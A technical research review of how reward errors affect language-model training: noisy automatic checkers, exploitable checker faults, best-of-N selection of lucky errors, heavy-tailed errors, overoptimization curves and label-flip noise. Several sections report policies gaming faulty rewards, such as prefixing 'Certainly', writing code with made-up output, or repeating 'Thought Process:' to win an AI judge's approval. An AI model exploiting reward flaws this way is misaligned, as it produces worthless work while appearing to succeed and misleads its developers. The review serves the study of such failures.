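Researchers have studied fresh error mostly with automatic checkers, which compare a mathematical answer with an answer key or run tests on a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the checker's verdict as the reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, without preference data or a learned reward model. Researchers can start with a reliable checker, add errors at a known rate and measure how much they harm training.

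Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, wrong answers earn ρ⁺ on average and right answers earn 1 − ρ⁻. The gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and below zero wrong answers earn more.

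In KL-penalized training, a smaller reward gap acts like a smaller β. Suppose the base policy answers 20% of questions correctly. With a perfect checker and β = 4, the optimized policy answers 93% correctly. With a checker that has J = 0.5, it answers only 65% correctly, and doubling β to 8 brings it back to 93%.

This resolves an apparent conflict between two theoretical results. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, concluded that random checker errors slow training but don't change the final accuracy as long as J is positive. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that errors strictly lower the final accuracy, though it stays above the base policy's. The first result assumes no KL penalty, which amounts to an unlimited β, so any positive J is eventually enough to reach the same accuracy. The second assumes a fixed penalty, so a smaller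 J permanently weakens the optimization.

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used no KL penalty, trained for 1,410 steps and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted (ρ⁺) | Right answers rejected (ρ⁻) | Problems solved after training | Difference from the J = 0 run, in points |
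| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +7.4 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +2.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.2 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −13.2 |

Accuracy rose by 0.6 points in the run at J = 0 even though its rewards carried no information about correctness, so the other runs' gains should be measured from that run. Measured this way, the checker with J = 0.7 produced 70% of the gain from a perfect checker, and the two with J = 0.3 produced 35% and 16%. At J = −0.1 the model lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong responses may have contributed, since the software cuts them off and marks them wrong, which lowers J further.

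The noisy runs with positive J were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment is consistent with the claim about equal final accuracy but doesn't test it. J alone doesn't determine the results, because the two checkers with J = 0.3 gave different ones. The likely reason is the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When most answers are wrong, a checker that rejects many right answers gives almost every response a 0, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives each rare success a large weight. The learning signal at the untrained model's accuracy is about 2.3 times as strong for this checker as for the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers, according to the formula of Rad and colleagues.

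El Mansouri and colleagues tested more closely spaced values of J on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a version of GRPO that skips the division. Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% with a perfect checker, then 71.1%, 69.4%, 65.9%, 62.2% and 48.4% as J fell to 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Over the same values, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.7% to 60.1%, 59.8%, 53.0%, 50.2% and 35.0%. About half of each model's loss came between J = 0.3 and J = 0.1. They did not run J = 0, so the results don't show how much of the remaining accuracy came from the checker.

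Errors at the same rate can do different amounts of damage depending on which verdicts they affect together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and drew new errors each time the model saw a problem. In one version, an error reversed every test result for the whole group of responses to a prompt. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score on held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached without errors when up to 20% of groups were affected, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

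Reversing whole groups is a mild form of error. It flips the sign of every comparison in the group, so at an error rate of 20%, the reversed groups cancel a quarter of the correct groups' contribution and leave 60% of the error-free signal. Independent errors also scramble the comparisons within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual test results instead, Qwen3 8B's best score was 85.4, compared with 89.1 when they reversed 10% of groups and 90.0 with no errors. The 85.4 figure is based on only two runs.

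At an error rate of 50%, the test results carried no information on average, but the model still lost reward whenever it failed to put its program in a code block. A run with J = 0 can therefore still contain a useful signal, so researchers who use one as a baseline have to check what else the reward depends on.

Some models tolerate far less reward error than J predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

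### Mistakes a policy can learn to trigger

A checker's mistakes are systematic if they depend on something in the response. For example, a checker might accept any answer that contains a certain word. Because the mistake recurs whenever the word appears, a policy can learn to cause it by using the word.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of mistake directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers for up to 500 steps, using a checker with one deliberate fault at a time. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved at the first attempt. Before training, the share was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

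| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
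| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. Wrongly rejecting a format did little harm because the models learned to avoid that format. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

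Wrongly accepting answers did far more damage. The two trigger words always earned full reward, so both spread. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound working, and lost accuracy because nothing pushed them to improve further. Models trained with "python" wrote code and made up its output. Whether a behaviour spreads depends on its covariance with the learned reward, but the harm it then does depends on its association with true quality.

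Egashira and colleagues measured this association in the base models before training, as the average true advantage of the responses that contain a phrase. They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of 51 three-word trigger phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in wrong answers, and to a plateau if they tended to appear in right ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers mostly died out before the model could exploit them.

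The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger is rewarded. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This is probably because a model that learns to add correctly can earn a reward about 90% of the time, more often than a trick that works half the time.

A checker's initial error rate does little to predict which errors optimization will amplify. The checker that tolerated near misses accepted a growing share of wrong answers, reaching nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Restricting the tolerance to answers on one side of the right value made the checker more accurate at first, but the results were worse, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

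These faults were artificial, but policies also find natural ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which an AI judge tended to approve responses that began like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

### Selecting lucky errors

Random errors in a reward model can mislead optimization even when the model has no systematic bias. Suppose N responses are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-N then picks the response with the largest positive error. On average that error is 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The learned reward rises by these amounts, while the true reward doesn't change.

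If the responses do differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the share in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality and error are independent and both normal,

real share of the gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error have equal variances, half of the gain is real. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, 20% is. The following table assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both.

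| N | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward | Gain in true reward with an error-free model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

When reward errors are normal and independent, the gap between learned and true reward widens as N grows, but the true reward keeps rising. These errors make optimization less effective and make the policy look better than it is, but they can't cause overoptimization at any N.

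Independent error does even less harm in KL-penalized training. If the learned reward is quality q plus error e, each response's weight is exp(βq) × exp(βe). When e is independent of q, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. The optimized policy then has exactly the same average quality as one trained at the same β on error-free rewards. Its KL divergence is larger, though, because the policy also moves towards responses with positive errors. If q and e are normally distributed with equal variance, the divergence doubles, and a developer who caps the divergence instead of fixing β gets 71% of the error-free gain, the same fraction as in the table.

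This argument assumes that the error is independent of quality and that the average of exp(βe) is finite. If either assumption is false, the error can cause the failures that normally distributed errors don't.

### When extreme errors are too common

The average of exp(βe) is infinite for every positive β if the error has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Incomes and city sizes have heavy tails, while normal distributions have light ones.

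*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines KL-penalized training when the learned reward has a heavy tail under the base policy. It shows that some policies then combine an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If errors cause the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, these policies may be no better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.

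A policy can gain a lot of learned reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays small. Suppose a response from the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t², so one response in a million scores above 1,000. A new policy produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average learned reward rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. Another policy likewise changes only how often it produces scores above a million, which it does once in 100,000 responses. Its average also rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015. A limit on KL divergence can therefore keep almost every response unchanged without preventing the gain in learned reward.

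With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in learned reward. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They found that tails matter in a similar way for a policy that keeps every response scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to the base policy's level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, and grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough.

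The reassuring theorems assume that a reward model's errors are independent of a response's true quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems to fail in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates confident writing makes larger errors on confident responses, and confidence may be related to quality. The theorem about low-divergence policies doesn't need this assumption, but it shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them.

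*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of quality. It finds no serious problem when the two are jointly normal, even if they are correlated. But when the error is heavy-tailed and depends on a light-tailed quality, more optimization can harm the goal, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

Best-of-N limits the runaway scores because it can select an extreme response only if the base policy generates one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones, the learned reward under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N. This bound doesn't prevent gains in true quality from being lost. Gui and colleagues showed that when true quality has a maximum and errors are independent of quality, the effect of increasing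 N depends on the tails of the errors. With normal errors, average quality climbs towards the maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off between the base policy's average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the base policy's average.

### When bad responses have larger errors

Even normally distributed errors can cause overoptimization if they are larger on bad responses than on good ones. Suppose half of the base policy's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the good responses and 1.5 on the bad ones. It ranks a good response above a bad one 74% of the time, which would look respectable on a benchmark. Best-of-2 returns a good response 62% of the time, best-of-10 46% and best-of-100 only 3%, because nearly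 all the highest scores belong to bad responses whose reward the model greatly overestimated.

Gui and colleagues proved that, as N grows without bound, best-of-N ends up selecting responses from whichever quality level has the largest error variance. If that level is below average, the result is worse than choosing at random. In their simulations, one reward model that failed in this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. High error variance among bad responses seems a more realistic danger than a heavy tail, because bad responses can be wrong in many unfamiliar ways, and a reward model may score some of them as excellent.

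### What the measured tails look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were approximately normally distributed on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the other model's scores were roughly normal, while the evidence for Starling was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. Even the best one would have been a very inefficient way for a policy to raise its score, since using it 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average score and more than 13 to the KL divergence.

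This is good evidence against the catastrophic case for those models, but it has limits. The measurements are of the learned reward, because nobody can observe the error alone. A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, which strong optimization can still reach. The shape of the tail may also differ between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes it with a separate number for each prompt.

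Gui and colleagues have since measured the consequences directly, using the correctness of checkable answers as the true reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no best-of-N accuracy curve fell from its peak by a statistically clear amount. When they saw only the answer, one curve did, for a reward model called Tulu. The accuracy of the answers it selected peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256, with a plausible range of 3 to 9 points.

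A second test covered 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt from four base policies. Failures near the top of the score range were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. This is encouraging for best-of-N at the values of N that developers can easily run. It doesn't show what happens at larger values, since a pool of 256 responses would usually miss a fault that affects one response in 10,000.

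### The overoptimization curves

The best-known demonstration of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They replaced human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward, so that they could measure the true reward easily. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked each policy's score under both the small model and the large one.

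The learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true reward:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly overoptimization offsets that gain. Both depend on the reward model. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

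Under the best-of-N formula, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it falls back to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The two methods aren't comparable at equal KL divergence, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy to achieve the same gain.

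Larger reward models and more data raised the true reward that optimization could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the true reward reached at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though this could depend on the training settings.

The labels in this experiment contained no random error, because the large model always chose the response it scored higher. Cleaning the labels would not have prevented the decline. The small models' errors came from limited data and capacity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that independent normal error would have let the true reward keep rising, so the actual errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the responses.

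Their curves did not show how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues studied this in a newer version of the experiment, using learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. This law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, and it held for both noisy Bradley–Terry labels and perfectly consistent ones.

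The law resembles the selection of lucky errors, because the expected maximum of N normal draws also grows roughly as the square root of log N. Preference data let a developer identify the best of a limited number of candidates, and optimizing beyond that number selects mainly for error. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 11%. It also justifies about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, which for best-of-N means a roughly tenfold increase in N. These figures cover only the error from having too few comparisons, not annotator bias.

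## How much random labelling error a reward model tolerates

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly even when random mistakes have reversed a fifth or more of its training labels. These mistakes still shrink the gaps between rewards and reduce the information each label provides, and in a finite dataset some of them leave lasting errors in the scores.

### How flips shrink the reward gaps

Suppose annotators would choose A over B with probability P, and a slip then reverses each answer with probability ε. The dataset records a choice of A when an annotator favours A and doesn't slip, or favours B and does:

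recorded share for A = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

Subtracting one half from this gives (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2). Flips therefore multiply every preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 at a flip rate of 20%. The majority preference in each comparison stays the same as long as ε is below 50%, and at 50% the labels are random.

Smaller majorities give smaller learned gaps. The table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the recorded shares at a flip rate of 20%.

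| True reward gap | Choices of the better response without flips | Recorded choices with 20% flips | Learned gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Large reward gaps shrink the most. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the better response can win at most 80% of the recorded comparisons, so the learned gap for a pair can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

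Because the shrinkage is uneven, the gaps no longer add up. If A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, the two learned gaps sum to 1.97, but comparing A with C directly gives 1.32, so no set of scores can match all three. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry fit has gaps of 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58. It ranks A, B and C correctly, but predicts too few choices of A over B (69% instead of 73%) and too many of A over C (83% instead of 79%).

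The learned ranking can be wrong when annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose response A is 4.5 points above C, and annotators compare the two directly, which gives a learned gap of 1.35. Response D is 4 points above C, but annotators never compare D with C directly. They compare each with a response halfway between them, and the model adds the two learned gaps, which puts D 1.97 above C. D then outranks A, even though the majority label is correct for every pair compared. More labels on the same pairs would not fix this. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in real datasets, where reward models also share information between pairs through common features.

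Annotators who are merely less decisive don't cause this problem. If they follow the Bradley–Terry formula with every reward gap halved, the learned gaps are half the true ones, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C still sum to the gap from A to C.

### What the shrinkage does to the policy

Shrinkage alone doesn't affect best-of-N, but in KL-penalized training it acts like a smaller β. Suppose the base policy writes two responses equally often, and one is better by 1 point. At β = 2, training on the true rewards raises the better response's share to 88%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the share reaches only 76%, and β would have to rise to 3.5 to restore 88%.

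Developers commonly rescale rewards before training, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Rescaling can undo shrinkage that affects all reward gaps by the same proportion, but not the extra shrinkage of large gaps. This matters most for rare, terrible responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is dangerous, with a true reward 10 points below the rest. At β = 2, training on the true rewards would make it about 500 million times rarer. If the reward model learned the gap from direct comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped, training would make it only 16 times rarer.

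### The cost in data

The number of labels needed to detect a preference depends on how far the preference is from 50%. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies that distance by 1 − 2ε. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, a developer then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the preference equally reliably.

| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with no flips | Value of 100,000 labels, in error-free labels |
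| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 |

Cutting the flip rate from 30% to 20% therefore helps as much as collecting 2.25 times as many labels. The table applies to close pairs. Flips do more damage when one response is clearly better, because they add randomness to choices that had very little. With 20% of labels flipped, a developer needs about 11 times as many labels to measure a reward gap of 3 as precisely as without flips.

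If 20% of a dataset's labels are already flipped and a researcher reverses a random 30% of all labels, the total flip rate is 38%, because some of the new flips correct old ones. Each source of flips multiplies the amount of data needed, so this dataset is about as informative as an error-free one a seventeenth its size. Experiments that add flips to real human labels start with an unknown error rate, so the total rate they test is higher than the one they report.

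The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² comes from the theory of learning with noisy labels. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed in 1988 that a learner can still find a good rule when random noise flips each label at a fixed rate ε below one half, though the number of examples it needs grows by this factor. Their argument carries over to reward models. If a model ranks a share e of pairs wrongly, it contradicts a share (1 − 2ε)e + ε of the noisy labels. This share rises with e, so given enough data, the model with the fewest true errors also contradicts the fewest noisy labels.

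The same formula helps interpret test results. On a test set with 20% of its labels flipped, a reward model that ranks 85% of pairs correctly scores 71%, and one that ranks 75% correctly scores 65%. The measured difference is 6 points, though the true difference is 10.

In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues extended the theory to binary labels whose two classes are flipped at different rates, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. Learning then depends on 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, the same quantity J that determined how well automatic checkers could train a policy. When both rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε.

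Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a related result for language models trained for a limited number of steps. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. When the clusters are compact and well separated, errors on new examples stay close to zero until the flip rate ε comes within a certain distance of 50%. That distance is proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels, so increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 shrinks it almost eightfold. When the clusters overlap more, the data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors.

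Their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. They trained it on statements about AI behaviour whose original labels had few errors, after flipping up to half of those labels. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the clusters were 18.3 units apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. So even for one model, no single flip rate is safe for every preference. The model tolerates more noise in preferences it already represents clearly, and comparisons between two long answers are probably harder to separate than these statements.

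### When some pairs attract more errors

Annotators mislabel some pairs more often than others. According to Pan and colleagues, ambiguous or complex prompts typically produce more disagreement, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content and on how the two responses relate to each other.

The formula still applies to each pair separately. If the flip rate varies but stays below 50% on every pair, the majority label on each pair stays the same, but the reward gaps shrink by different amounts. For example, if the rate is 40% on pairs with a true gap of 0.5 and 5% on pairs with a gap of 4, the learned gaps are 0.10 and 2.65. A policy trained on these scores learns to avoid bad responses but gets little signal for choosing between good ones, which is the choice it faces most often once training has removed the bad ones.

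An acceptable average can also hide pairs with a flip rate above 50%. If a dataset has no flips on two thirds of its pairs and a 60% flip rate on the rest, the average is 20%. Yet in the affected third, responses that annotators would choose 88% of the time win only 42% of recorded comparisons. More data would reinforce the wrong order in the model, as it would with a consistent bias. Im and Li say their theorem holds for unequal flip rates if ε is set to the average, but this can be safe only when the rates are unrelated to the content of the responses.

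Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested an extreme case by reversing every label on a chosen 30% of pairs. Reversing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the learned preferences, while reversing those with the largest gaps left them mostly intact. This is surprising because pairs with large gaps would seem to carry the clearest information about what annotators like. Since every label in the chosen group was wrong, the result is little evidence of how ordinary mistakes on close pairs affect a reward model.

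### How much accuracy survives

The best-known evidence that reward models tolerate randomly reversed labels comes from Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They reversed a share of the training labels at random in each of four public datasets, then trained reward models on each dataset from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs after training with 30% of the training labels reversed, as a percentage of the peak accuracy.

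| Dataset | OPT-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS (Chatbot Arena votes) | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that flipping labels has little effect until 30% to 40% of them are flipped. They saw the same pattern on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

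Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the losses look small, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If the peak were 70%, guessing would reach 71% of it. With that peak, Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF would drop to 55% accuracy, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Llama2-7B-chat, which keeps 92.7% of its peak accuracy, would lose about a quarter. The results for UltraFeedback and LMSYS are more reassuring.

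The models' confidence fell much further than their accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities they gave to the better response gathered around 50%, as the formula predicts. They reached 50% sooner for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other two datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to start with. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels improved calibration, reducing the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results from 0.183 to 0.086, so the original model had probably been overconfident.

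Wu repeated the experiment on the full HH-RLHF training set with two other models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%, which left it no better than chance. But its average reward gap had already halved with about 16% of labels reversed, while Gemma's halved with about 33%.

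The formula predicts that any gap halves by a flip rate of 25% at the latest, and that large gaps halve sooner. DeBERTa's result fits this prediction, but Gemma's doesn't. The Gemma figure may be imprecise, because it comes from a curve fitted to five flip rates with three training runs each. A model trained for one pass over a finite dataset also may not reach the gaps that the formula gives for unlimited data.

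Two 2026 studies tested other models and losses. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained Gemma-2B-it on 40,000 comparisons with 10% to 40% label noise. At 40%, their Bayesian model beat the plain Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7% and matched Bradley–Terry models trained with 10% to 20% noise, so the plain model's performance had clearly fallen a lot by that point. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and labels that record the strength of each preference. The model still learned useful preferences when random labels replaced half of the originals, but a random label reverses the preference at most about half the time, so this corresponds to a flip rate of 25% or less.

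None of these reward models has more than 8 billion parameters. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, but Llama2-7B did worse than the two smaller models on HH-RLHF.

### From reward model to policy

Gao and colleagues tested how labelling errors affect the trained policy. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used them to label pairs of responses, adding errors to between 5% and 50% of the labels. They then trained a 770-million-parameter language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They measured how often the trained policy's response scored higher on the true reward than the original policy's, both in summarizing Reddit posts and in answering in a helpful dialogue.

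Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The abstract reports only the 30-point loss, which makes policies sound more fragile than they were at moderate noise rates. At 45% noise, the trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons.

This curve broadly agrees with the accuracy results. Both bend at about the same place because each label loses a larger share of its value as the flip rate rises. Going from 20% to 30% flips cuts a label's value to a bit less than half, and going from 30% to 40% cuts what remains to a quarter. A dataset with more labels than it needs can make up for the earlier losses but not the later ones.

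Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: random flips, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula with shrunken gaps, and labels from a reward model with normally distributed errors. All three did about the same harm at equal noise rates. Only flips break the additivity of the gaps as described above, so that effect was probably minor here. A stronger KL penalty didn't help and sometimes made results worse, which makes sense if noise has already weakened the training signal.

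A small fall in accuracy can still mean a large loss for the policy. Suppose that quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, an assumption that Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use to relate accuracy to overoptimization. Best-of-N then keeps the following share of the gain in true reward from a perfect reward model, whatever the value of N:

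share of the gain kept = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of the perfect model's gain |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 55% | 16% |

When a reward model's accuracy drops from 70% to 65%, it keeps 93% of that accuracy but only 77% of the gain it gives a policy. Shen and colleagues' results on HH-RLHF would therefore mean substantial losses for a policy, even with the reward models that look robust.

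Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of policies optimized against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and optimized policies against the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Policies optimized against equally accurate models could perform quite differently.

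Flips in these experiments sometimes made the true reward fall, beyond weakening its gains. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, its score hardly fell as best-of-N became stronger, but when the model trained with 15% flips took that role, its score eventually declined when nearly any of the other models was used for selection. Independent normal errors can't cause such a decline, so the differences between these models must have had some other structure.

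How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy improvement also depends on the test pairs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the policy. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training data predicted the improvement far better.

Sun and colleagues tested stronger selection, best-of-500, with simulated annotators who made fewer mistakes on pairs with larger gaps in true reward. As the error rate rose from 5% to 38%, gains in true reward fell more steeply for Bradley–Terry models than for simple classifiers that predict whether each response won. Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. A reward model's tolerance for noise therefore also depends on the training loss.

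### Why accuracy misses the damage

Accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the gap between its scores is 0.01 or 3, so it doesn't detect shrinking gaps. Razin and colleagues proved that small gaps can slow training even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. If the policy's likely responses get nearly equal scores, the training signal is very weak, and the true reward can rise more slowly than it would with a much less accurate model whose scores are further apart. The minimum training time for a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. If flipped labels shrank every gap to 60% of its original size, the variance would fall to 36% of its original value and the minimum time would rise by about 40%, unless the developer rescaled the rewards.

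Lost confidence can't be the whole explanation, since best-of-N doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps. Wen and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the calibration of a reward model's probabilities and the policy's performance (0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for reinforcement learning), compared with about 0.66 for accuracy in the same test. Their reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so the scale of the rewards mattered less than it would with a penalty at a fixed β.

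The rest of the damage comes from wrong rankings. Flips cancel out with unlimited data, but a finite dataset has only a limited number of similar pairs for each kind of response, and sometimes most of their labels are wrong. Suppose the reward model ranks each kind of pair by the majority of k labels, and one response is so much better than the other that only a flip can produce a wrong label.

| Flip rate | Wrong rankings, k = 1 | Wrong rankings, k = 5 | Wrong rankings, k = 25 |
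| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 2% |
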